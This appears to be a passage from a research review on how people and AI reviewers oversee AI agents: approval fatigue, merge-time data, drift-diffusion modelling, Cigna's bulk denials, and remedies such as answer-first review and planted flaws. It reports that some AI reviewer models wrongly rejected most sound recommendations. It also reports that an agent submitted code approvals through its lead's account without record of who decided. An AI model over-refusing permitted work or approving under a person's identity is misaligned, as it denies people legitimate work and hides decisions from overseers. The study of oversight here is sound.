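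People mostly gave reasons other than haste for reading requests less closely. A third of the survey respondents said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee "stopped caring" after many similar requests and said there were too many requests to go through. Three interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated environment where it can do little damage. Another complained that having to click every ten seconds defeated the point of a fast tool.

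Two interviewees did mention deadlines. One said they often approved requests without much thought when rushing to finish something. The other described having three hours to deliver a piece of work, reading none of the generated code, and testing it afterwards. These accounts directly support the claim that haste leads to approval, but they are self-reports from two people.

Some of these reasons are better than others. A long record of harmless requests is evidence that the next one is probably harmless, and a sandbox makes a miss less serious. A deadline or a large number of requests only makes it harder to spare time for checking. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers against treating repeated approval as a settled preference.

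Both surveys rely on people's descriptions of their own habits, and people may overestimate how careful they are. Nearly half of Salerno and colleagues' respondents said they read requests carefully, but fewer than one in seven of Anthropic's testers caught a clearly dangerous command. These were different people in different conditions, so the gap suggests overestimation but doesn't establish it.

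### How long approvals take

Anthropic's figures don't include how long anyone looked at a prompt. For finished code, public records at least show when somebody proposed a change and when it was accepted. On GitHub, a site where developers share code, a proposed change is called a "pull request" and accepting it is called "merging".

Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, analysed pull requests that AI agents opened between December 2024 and July 2025. Of those that were merged, 57.7% were merged within six minutes. The median time to merge was 2.2 hours for pull requests that drew a review or comment. In projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 9.6% of the agents' pull requests were merged within two minutes without any recorded review or comment, compared with 2.9% of the people's.

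Those few minutes are not a decision time, a term Russo avoids because a bot sometimes closes or merges the pull request. A developer may also have watched the agent work and read its code before the pull request existed, in which case the measurement starts after the review has ended. If the request waits for somebody to notice it, the measured time is mostly waiting time.

*3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) reports that agents' pull requests merged faster than people's in every month, but the agents' median time to merge rose from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours by early 2026, so approval doesn't seem to be getting steadily faster. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) also found faster merging for agents, but the effect size was negligible. *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026) counted 4,274 rejections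 among 11,048 closed agent pull requests, or 39%, which happens to match the figure for Claude Code's plans.

*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) compared the earlier and later reviews of 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests, 11,429 reviews in all. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Comments per review fell by 22% between people's first tenth of reviews and their last tenth. But reviewers also took longer to respond, with the median time between the opening of a pull request and its review rising from 3.9 to 13.5 hours.

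Yu and colleagues think that reviewers got used to the agents and inspected their code less, and that the longer times reflect a growing queue. The fall in comments is limited evidence of less inspection, because better code would also lead to more approvals and fewer comments. Approvals were more closely related to the number of reviews a person had done than to the date, which is some evidence against better code as the explanation, but the two rise together for any one reviewer. Approval of pull requests written by people fell over the same period, so reviewers hadn't become more lenient about everything. Yu and colleagues accept that without a measure of code quality they can't rule out that the agents improved.

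An approval record may not show whether a person made the decision. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines the records of a financial software startup where Manji was technical lead. From 3 October 2026, all 263 merges into the main version of the product, excluding a bot's routine updates, had an approval from an account other than the change author's. For 71 of them, the only valid approval was submitted by an AI agent through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agent, but nobody recorded which.

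On one afternoon, an engineer at the startup approved eight pull requests in ten minutes, each with a written review of at least 459 characters. The written reviews make it less likely that the engineer was careless, despite the speed. One of the company's engineers explained that AI agents read the code and draft such reviews, and that the engineer then checks their findings and decides. The same engineer said it took "close to zero effort" to approve already reviewed code again after an update that left the changes untouched.

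Decision times would be hard to interpret even if they were recorded accurately, because easy items take less time. Suppose the engineer in the running example favors neither approving nor rejecting and keeps both thresholds at 2, with the same noise as before. Nine out of ten commands are easy to judge, with a drift rate of 2 per second, and the tenth is hard, with a drift rate of 0.25 per second.

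| | Easy commands | Hard commands |
|---|---|---|
| Mean decision time | 1.0 s | 3.7 s |
| Error rate | 0.03% | 27% |
| Share of all her errors | 1% | 99% |

If a manager read each command before approving it, she would find almost no mistakes when she rechecked her quickest approvals. She would find many more if she had approved commands without reading them. To tell which she was doing, the company would need to know how long she took to decide on commands of similar difficulty and which of those commands were dangerous. None of the records above contains both.

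### When the quick answer was to reject

Doctors at Cigna, a large American health insurer, denied more than 300,000 payment requests over two months, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each, according to a 2023 investigation by Rucker, Miller and Armstrong for the news organisations ProPublica and The Capitol Forum. A system called PxDx let the doctors reject a claim on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. A former Cigna doctor, quoted in Becker's *Cigna physicians deny claims en masse without reading them*, said that it took ten seconds to deny 50 claims at a time.

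Cigna told ProPublica that the reporting was "biased and incomplete". It said the system speeds up payment by automatically approving claims submitted with the correct diagnosis codes. Cigna (2023) added that the process covers a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. In a statement quoted in InsuranceNewsNet's *Cigna asks court to toss lawsuit accusing it of improperly rejecting claims*, the company said the review takes place after treatment, so patients are not denied care. In its answer to a lawsuit over the system, Cigna (2025) denied that PxDx is an "algorithm" and pointed out that the court had dismissed some of the claims against it.

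The company's own account helps explain why the quick answer was to reject. If the system had already approved the claims with matching codes, the doctors saw mainly the ones it had picked out for denial, so they had reason to expect that denial was correct. They could also deny a whole batch with one click, while disagreeing would presumably have meant opening a file. In drift-diffusion terms, a doctor who never opens the file starts at the "reject" threshold. The 1.2 seconds is then the time spent on a batch divided by the number of claims in it, not the time anyone spent weighing a single claim.

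The doctors' quick denials count against the idea that hurried people prefer to say yes, but not against the idea that they accept whatever a system has prepared for them. The doctors rejected patients' claims by clicking to approve denials the system had proposed. A doctor who quickly denies a claim and an engineer who quickly approves an agent's plan may both be accepting the system's proposal.

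The speed of the denials also does not prove that they were wrong. ProPublica's main example was a denied claim for a vitamin D deficiency test. RACmonitor's *ProPublica Report on Bulk Medical Claim Denials Misses the Mark* disputes that example, although its author has little doubt that Cigna and every other insurer deny some claims they should pay. Estimating how many of the denials were false rejections would require reviewing the files behind a sample of them.

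## Which changes to a review process improve which part of the decision?

Suppose the engineer hurries through 1,000 plans, 100 of which are flawed. She starts nearer "approve" because she knows that most plans are sound, and she tolerates a 5% error rate, so she misses 47 of the flawed plans. Her company could get her to gather more evidence, make the evidence clearer, or change what she expects to find. In the drift-diffusion model, each change on its own would have these effects:

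| Change | Flawed plans missed (of 100) | Sound plans rejected (of 900) | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 | 3 | 1.8 s |
| Higher thresholds (1% error tolerated) | 9 | 1 | 5.5 s |
| Twice the drift rate, same thresholds | 22 | 0 | 1.1 s |
| Starting point midway between the thresholds | 5 | 45 | 5.3 s |

Higher thresholds reduce both kinds of error, but decisions take three times as long. Clearer evidence reduces both and also saves time. With a neutral starting point, the reviewer misses the fewest flawed plans, but she still makes 50 errors in total because she makes 42 fewer misses and 42 more false rejections. This change is an improvement only if a miss is worse than a false rejection.

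### More time

Extra time helps only if the reviewer uses it and there is more evidence to find. Haduong and Smith tested a task with very little to find in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*. Their 302 participants judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, which people can do only about 55% of the time. They gave a first answer, saw the verdict of an AI that was right on half of the reviews, and then gave a final answer. Each person judged eight reviews under each of three pay schemes:

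| Scheme | Payment | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| Bonus | 50 cents for each right answer | Took about 30 seconds per review |
| Penalty | The same bonus, minus 80 cents for each wrong answer | Took 40% longer over the first answer and 10% longer over the advice |
| Time limit | 50 cents for a right answer within 30 seconds | Took about 20 seconds per review |

The penalty made people slower but hardly changed their accuracy. The model predicts this, since a person who is right 55% of the time and deliberates 40% longer should reach only about 56%. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, where people could work out the answer, money combined with immediate feedback did help.

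The time limit slightly lowered accuracy, even though people left a third of the time unused. Haduong and Smith think participants were anxious about the limit and relied more on the AI. But among people who also saw explanations of the AI's verdicts, the time limit made them less likely to accept the AI's advice when it was right and more likely to accept it when it was wrong. That looks more like poorer judgment than greater reliance on the AI.

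The statistical tests are less clear than the averages. The regression table shows that pressure reduced how often people kept a right answer against wrong advice (p < 0.001), but the text lists only explanation type as a predictor. The regression also codes the three pay schemes as steps on one scale, so it can't isolate the effect of the time limit.

Removing a deadline may not make people careful again. In the first of two experiments in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop and colleagues, 2024), 159 people solved logic puzzles in five-minute blocks, with on-screen timers in every other block. After one block with timers, people kept working quickly when the timers disappeared. Practice could explain some of this, but a company that eases its deadlines can't assume that reviewers will slow down.

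A more forceful remedy is to lock the "approve" button for a while. Earlier research on visual search suggests that this mainly prevents motor errors. When targets are rare, people get used to pressing "absent" and sometimes press it too soon. According to *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), an enforced delay or a chance to correct the answer prevented these errors in simple searches, but neither helped in difficult ones. An engineer who decides after two seconds may just wait out the rest of a ten-second lock.

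Delay has looked more promising when people have AI advice. Rastogi and colleagues found in 2022 that people given more time stayed closer to their own knowledge and accepted less of the AI's advice. Haduong and Smith's 2025 experiment gives reason for caution, because participants could have taken longer without penalty but left time unused.

### Fewer decisions

Reviewers with fewer items to judge could spend longer on each. With no initial leaning, the engineer needs about as long to review 100 plans with the thresholds at 1 as 30 plans with the thresholds at 2. If an automatic filter cleared the other 70, she could raise the thresholds to 2 and catch 88% of the flawed plans she sees, up from 73%. But if the filter cleared more than about 17% of the flawed plans, she would catch fewer in total than before.

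In the August 2026 study of a simulated assistant, Yan tested two ways of reducing the number of decisions people had to make. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond the assigned tasks. One group of participants approved or denied every action. For a second group, an AI model allowed some actions and passed the rest to the participant. A third group wrote a rule in advance for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never".

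| Design | People | Prompts per person | Overreaching actions blocked | Total time per person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every action | 34 | 18 | 59.6% | 142 s |
| Automated review | 44 | 10 | 53.9% | 120 s |
| User-written rules | 35 | 10.9 | 39.6% | 129 s, including writing the rules |

In the automated design, the model approved eight necessary actions and sent all seven overreaching ones to people for review. Overreaching actions therefore made up 70% of the prompts, compared with 39% when people saw every action, and people spent about 12 seconds on each prompt instead of 8. The extra time and the higher share of overreaching actions should both have led to more catches, but people blocked no more than before. They may not have noticed that the share had changed. The remaining prompts were also probably harder, in which case the extra time doesn't show that people were more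 careful.

User-written rules gave the least protection against overreach. People with rules blocked about 20 percentage points less overreach than people who reviewed every action themselves (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). They also blocked about 14 points less than automated review, but that difference was no longer reliable after correction for multiple comparisons. Rules did not reliably save time either. People felt equally in control under all three designs.

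The main reason is that most of the rules left the decision to the user. People chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about. People who reviewed every action individually approved only 40%. Part of that gap is due to selection, because anyone strict enough to choose "never" was not asked about those actions. But selection can't explain why the rules group stopped only 46% of attempts to read private messages, even counting automatic blocks, while people who reviewed every action stopped 65%.

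A "never" rule amounts to starting at the "reject" threshold. Every action in the study that involved private information was overreaching, so this rule would have blocked no acceptable actions there, but only 10 of 35 people chose it. People couldn't have known in advance that all these actions would be overreaching, and a cautious person might reasonably want to decide case by case. But people also approved 24 of the 56 overreaching actions that they had earlier said they would never allow.

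The actions were simulated and had no real consequences. Yan also assigned the last group of recruits only to the rules design. Leaving them out gave a similar result, but left only 16 people in that design. The experiment also can't show why people with rules approved more, since the designs differed in several ways.

### Judging before seeing the advice

Another remedy is to hide the AI's answer until the reviewer has given her own. Buçinca and colleagues found in 2021 that this reduced overreliance, but their participants were not under time pressure. Swaroop and colleagues added time pressure in their second experiment. Its 316 participants solved puzzles in which they prescribed medicines to imaginary aliens by applying logical rules to the aliens' symptoms. The AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, a second-best one 20% and a wrong one 20%. Participants worked for 20 minutes,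 either with no timers or with a countdown showing a recommended 60 seconds per puzzle.

| | Score, no timers | Score, timers | Time per puzzle, no timers | Time per puzzle, timers | Overreliance, no timers | Overreliance, timers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 66% | 51% | 86 s | 44 s | – | – |
| Advice first | 77% | 74% | 76 s | 41 s | 41% | 59% |
| Own answer first | 79% | 76% | 79 s | 55 s | 36% | 44% |
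| Random mix of the three | 73% | 73% | 76 s | 54 s | 50% | 44% |

(The score gives half a point for a second-best medicine. Overreliance is the share of the AI's wrong or second-best answers that people also gave.)

Timers significantly increased overreliance when people saw the AI's advice first. This is clearer evidence than the puzzle experiment with the 30-second limit that hurried people accept more AI errors. Some of the increase may have come from people's own mistakes, since those without an AI also did much worse under time pressure.

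With timers, people who answered before seeing the advice relied on bad advice significantly less than people who saw the advice first. The evidence that answering first reduced the effect of the timers is weaker. Overreliance rose by 8 points among people who answered first and by 18 points among those who saw the advice first, but the difference between those increases is only about 1.2 times its standard error.

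Answering before seeing the AI's advice took longer and didn't reliably improve the score. At these speeds, a person would earn about 22 points in 20 minutes if they saw the advice first and 17 if they answered first. Seeing more patients might matter more in an emergency room, while reducing overreliance might matter more for the engineer, whose job is to catch the AI's errors.

The drift-diffusion model can produce the same pattern. Suppose half of the plans are flawed, the checker is right 90% of the time, and the engineer's thresholds allow a 1% error rate. If she sees "approve" first, she starts closer to the approval threshold. She then decides in 5.5 seconds on average and misses 9% of the flawed plans that the checker wrongly recommends. If she judges alone first, she takes 9.0 seconds on average and misses 1% of them. By then she is 99% sure, so an ideal reviewer would keep that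 answer if the checker disagreed. But her overall error rate is 1% either way, because when she sees "approve" first, she also wrongly rejects fewer of the sound plans that the checker recommends.

Answering before seeing advice may help some people much more than others. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, Swaroop and colleagues separated people who relied heavily on bad advice from those who didn't. On hard puzzles, those who relied heavily on it scored 55% when they saw the advice first and 70% when they had to answer first. The others scored about the same either way and were faster when they saw the advice first. Reliance in the first half of the session predicted reliance in the second, so a company could in principle identify reviewers who rely heavily on bad advice and require only them to answer first.

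The timing of the pressure also matters. Cao and colleagues had earlier shortened the two stages of an answer-first design separately. Giving people less time before their first answer had no consistent effect on how much they relied on the advice, while giving them less time after the advice usually reduced their reliance. An engineer who has to rush the second stage may therefore keep her first answer, even when the checker has found a flaw she missed.

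### Clearer evidence

Better evidence is the most attractive remedy in the model because it can reduce both misses and false rejections without taking more time. With the thresholds at 1, doubling the drift rate from 0.5 to 1 lowers the error rate from 27% to 12% and shortens the average decision from 0.9 to 0.8 seconds. Raising the thresholds to 2 with the drift rate still at 0.5 would lower errors just as much, but the average decision would take 3 seconds.

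The best example comes from the AI reviewers that Chen and colleagues tested on restaurant recommendations. When the recommendation came with the most elaborate account of the assistant's checks, naming the restaurant in each customer review cut false rejections from 96% to 65% in Alibaba's Qwen3-Next-80B, from 75% to 54% in MiniMax-M2.5, and from 58% to 30% in Google's Gemma 3 27B. The reviewers still caught close to 100% of the bad recommendations.

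Chen and colleagues treat the excess rejections mainly as a shift in the criterion, but naming the restaurants also improved discrimination, because it reduced false rejections without reducing catches. The published rates imply that d' rose from about 0.7 to 2.0 in the Qwen model and from 2.2 to 2.9 in Gemma. Without the names, about 60% of the reasons the models gave for false rejections were that they couldn't tell which restaurant a review was about, a reason they never gave once the names were included. For the engineer, the equivalent might be a backup log that states which database it covers.

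An AI's explanation may not be evidence that its verdict is right. Haduong and Smith told ChatGPT each of their AI's verdicts and asked it to write a justification, which it could have done just as readily for the opposite verdict. These explanations improved people's use of the advice when they could only gain a bonus, but the penalty and the time limit cancelled the improvement. Benk and Miller's exploration interface gave no recommendation and kept people's criterion closest to where it was without an AI.

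Training can also help reviewers make better use of the same evidence. *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with ‘targetless’ search training* describes teaching novice screeners to recognise 14 categories of harmless item instead of the threats themselves. The screeners could then search simulated baggage effectively, so this training could be useful when threats are too varied to learn one by one. Reviewers of software plans might similarly learn to recognise routine steps so that unusual ones stand out.

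### Planted flaws

Mixing known flawed items into the queue raises the share of flawed items that reviewers see. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* explains that expecting more targets moves the starting point toward "target", which for the engineer means "reject". She should then miss fewer flawed plans but reject more sound ones.

Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to help people find rare targets in visual searches, including forcing them to respond more slowly. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that raised detection was adding short bursts in which targets were common and people got feedback. In that experiment, people searched 1,000 simulated bags, 2% of which contained a target, interrupted by ten bursts of 40 bags, half of which contained one. People missed no larger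 a share of targets in the rare-target bags than in the bursts, but they also made more false alarms, and d', a measure of how well they distinguished targets from non-targets, stayed about the same.

Later studies of cytologists and newly trained airport screeners found that bursts improved d' as well. But the benefit fades within a few dozen items, so Chen and Howe tried keeping targets common throughout. They compared two ways of dividing the same workload. In the standard design, two people checked every image and a third settled disagreements. In the alternative, one person checked each image and used the time saved to check extra images that always contained a target. The extra images raised the share with a target from 4% to 44%. Participants knew why the extra images were there and got feedback only on those. Reviewers then checked the answers on the ordinary images.

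When the targets were blurred discs resembling tumours, the planted images raised detections but almost tripled false alarms, to about 20%. Sensitivity did not improve. In an easier search for the letter T, there was weak evidence of better sensitivity, perhaps because people searched for 23 seconds instead of 14 before giving up. Only 14 people did the initial searching in each experiment, and the two designs differed in how many people saw each image. Chen and Howe nevertheless recommended against trying the method in clinics.

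The value of the trade depends on how bad each error is. Suppose the engineer has d' = 2, considers both errors equally bad, and uses the best criterion for the base rate she sees. If 10% of 1,000 real plans are flawed, she catches 46 flawed plans and rejects 16 sound ones. Planting about 600 flawed plans would raise the base rate to 44%, and she would then catch 81 of the 100 real flawed plans and reject 118 of the 900 sound ones. The 35 extra catches are worth the 102 extra false rejections only if a miss is at least 2.9 times as bad as a false rejection, even before counting the time she spends reviewing the planted plans.

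Feedback on every item makes people more reluctant to report rare targets, but feedback on planted items makes them more willing because it reminds them of what they missed. A company can overcorrect, however. Caruso and colleagues describe a mammography experiment in which exaggerated feedback about misses made people too ready to report a cancer.

Airports routinely use software to project stored X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs onto images of real bags, and use each officer's detection rate to identify who needs more training. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found that officers at one European airport detected 88% of the projected images. The study didn't compare officers with and without projected threats, so this result can't show whether the practice reduces misses.

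A detection rate also doesn't show whether an officer is good at spotting threats or just flags almost every bag. Airports could tell the difference by recording how often each officer flags bags without a projected threat, since nearly all of those bags are safe.

Planted items also have to look real. The 51 officers who rated 600 of these images judged that 34% had a visible flaw in the projection or an unrealistic scenario, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The figure was 65% for threats projected onto loose items in a tray and 8% for threats projected into bags. If officers learn to recognise the fakes, their measured detection rate will be higher than their detection rate for real threats. The engineer's company would have the same problem if all its planted plans deleted a table called "customers".

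### Equal effort for both answers

If rejecting a plan takes more work than approving it, a company can remove the imbalance in two ways, which have very different effects in the earlier example of the engineer. For her, approving a flawed plan was as bad as losing 20 minutes, and rejecting a sound one was as bad as losing 2. Every rejection also took her 3 minutes to write up. With d' = 2 and 10% of plans flawed, she caught 70% of flawed plans and rejected about 7% of sound ones.

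If she could reject a plan with one click, she would catch 85% of flawed plans and reject 17% of sound ones. For every 1,000 plans, that means 16 fewer misses and 93 more false rejections. Her d' doesn't change, so she only exchanges misses for false rejections, but on these figures the exchange is worthwhile. The avoided misses would have been as bad as losing 316 minutes, and the extra false rejections are as bad as losing 186. She would also save about six and a half hours on explanations.

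Requiring a written justification for approvals as well as rejections would restore the same balance, but the reviewer would then spend 50 hours writing and might start copying and pasting. With one-click rejection, the agent isn't told what was wrong and may submit the same flaw again. The company could ask the reviewer for a reason only after the rejection has taken effect, although she might learn to anticipate the question.

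All of this is a prediction. The stiff-handle experiments support its direction, since people favoured the answer that took less effort, but they don't show how much having to write an explanation affects a reviewer. A company could test the prediction fairly easily by randomly assigning reviewers to forms where approving and rejecting take equal or unequal effort, then comparing the rates of wrong approvals and wrong rejections on the same plans.

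### Handing the review to another AI

An AI reviewer doesn't get tired of clicking, but it still has a criterion, and the way the work is presented can move it. Chen and colleagues collected 4,551 usable judgments from their five models. Without the restaurants' names, the pooled results changed as follows when the assistant's account of its checking became more elaborate:

| Account of the checking | Catches | False rejections | d' | c |
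|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99% | 39% | 2.4 | −0.9 |
| Four-step summary | 99% | 50% | 2.3 | −1.1 |
| Check of each requirement | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |
| The same, plus a claim to have verified the requirement that the flawed option breaks | 100% | 60% | 2.7 | −1.6 |

A false claim of verification did not lead the models to approve flawed recommendations, but the longer accounts made some models reject more of the sound ones. False rejections rose from 58% to 96% in the Qwen model, but only from 22% to 30% and from 26% to 37% in two Claude Opus models from Anthropic. Even with the restaurants named, longer accounts increased false rejections in the three models not made by Anthropic.

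The pooled figures don't show a difference between the models. For Gemma, the published rates imply a d' of about 1.9 with no account and 2.2 with the most elaborate one, so only its criterion changed, moving toward rejection. For the Qwen model, d' appears to fall from 2.2 to 0.7, but that fall may not be real because the model's catches were already at the maximum.

If the Qwen model reviewed 1,000 of the engineer's plans at those rates, and 100 were flawed, it would approve only 36 and send back 964, including 864 sound plans that somebody would then have to find. The model's stated confidence wouldn't help find them, because it averaged 94.4 out of 100 when the model wrongly rejected a recommendation and 94.9 when it rightly accepted one.

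The near-perfect catch rate probably wouldn't carry over to such plans either. Every flawed recommendation in the experiment broke exactly one requirement, and the screen always showed a customer review that revealed the problem. Flaws in a database migration can be much harder to find, and a longer account of the checking might help with those.

For obvious flaws, detailed accounts are hard to justify. Chen and colleagues calculate that when half of the items are flawed, adding a detailed account is worthwhile only if missing a flawed item is at least 15 times as bad as rejecting a sound one. If only 10% were flawed and the error rates stayed the same, a miss would have to be about 135 times as bad.
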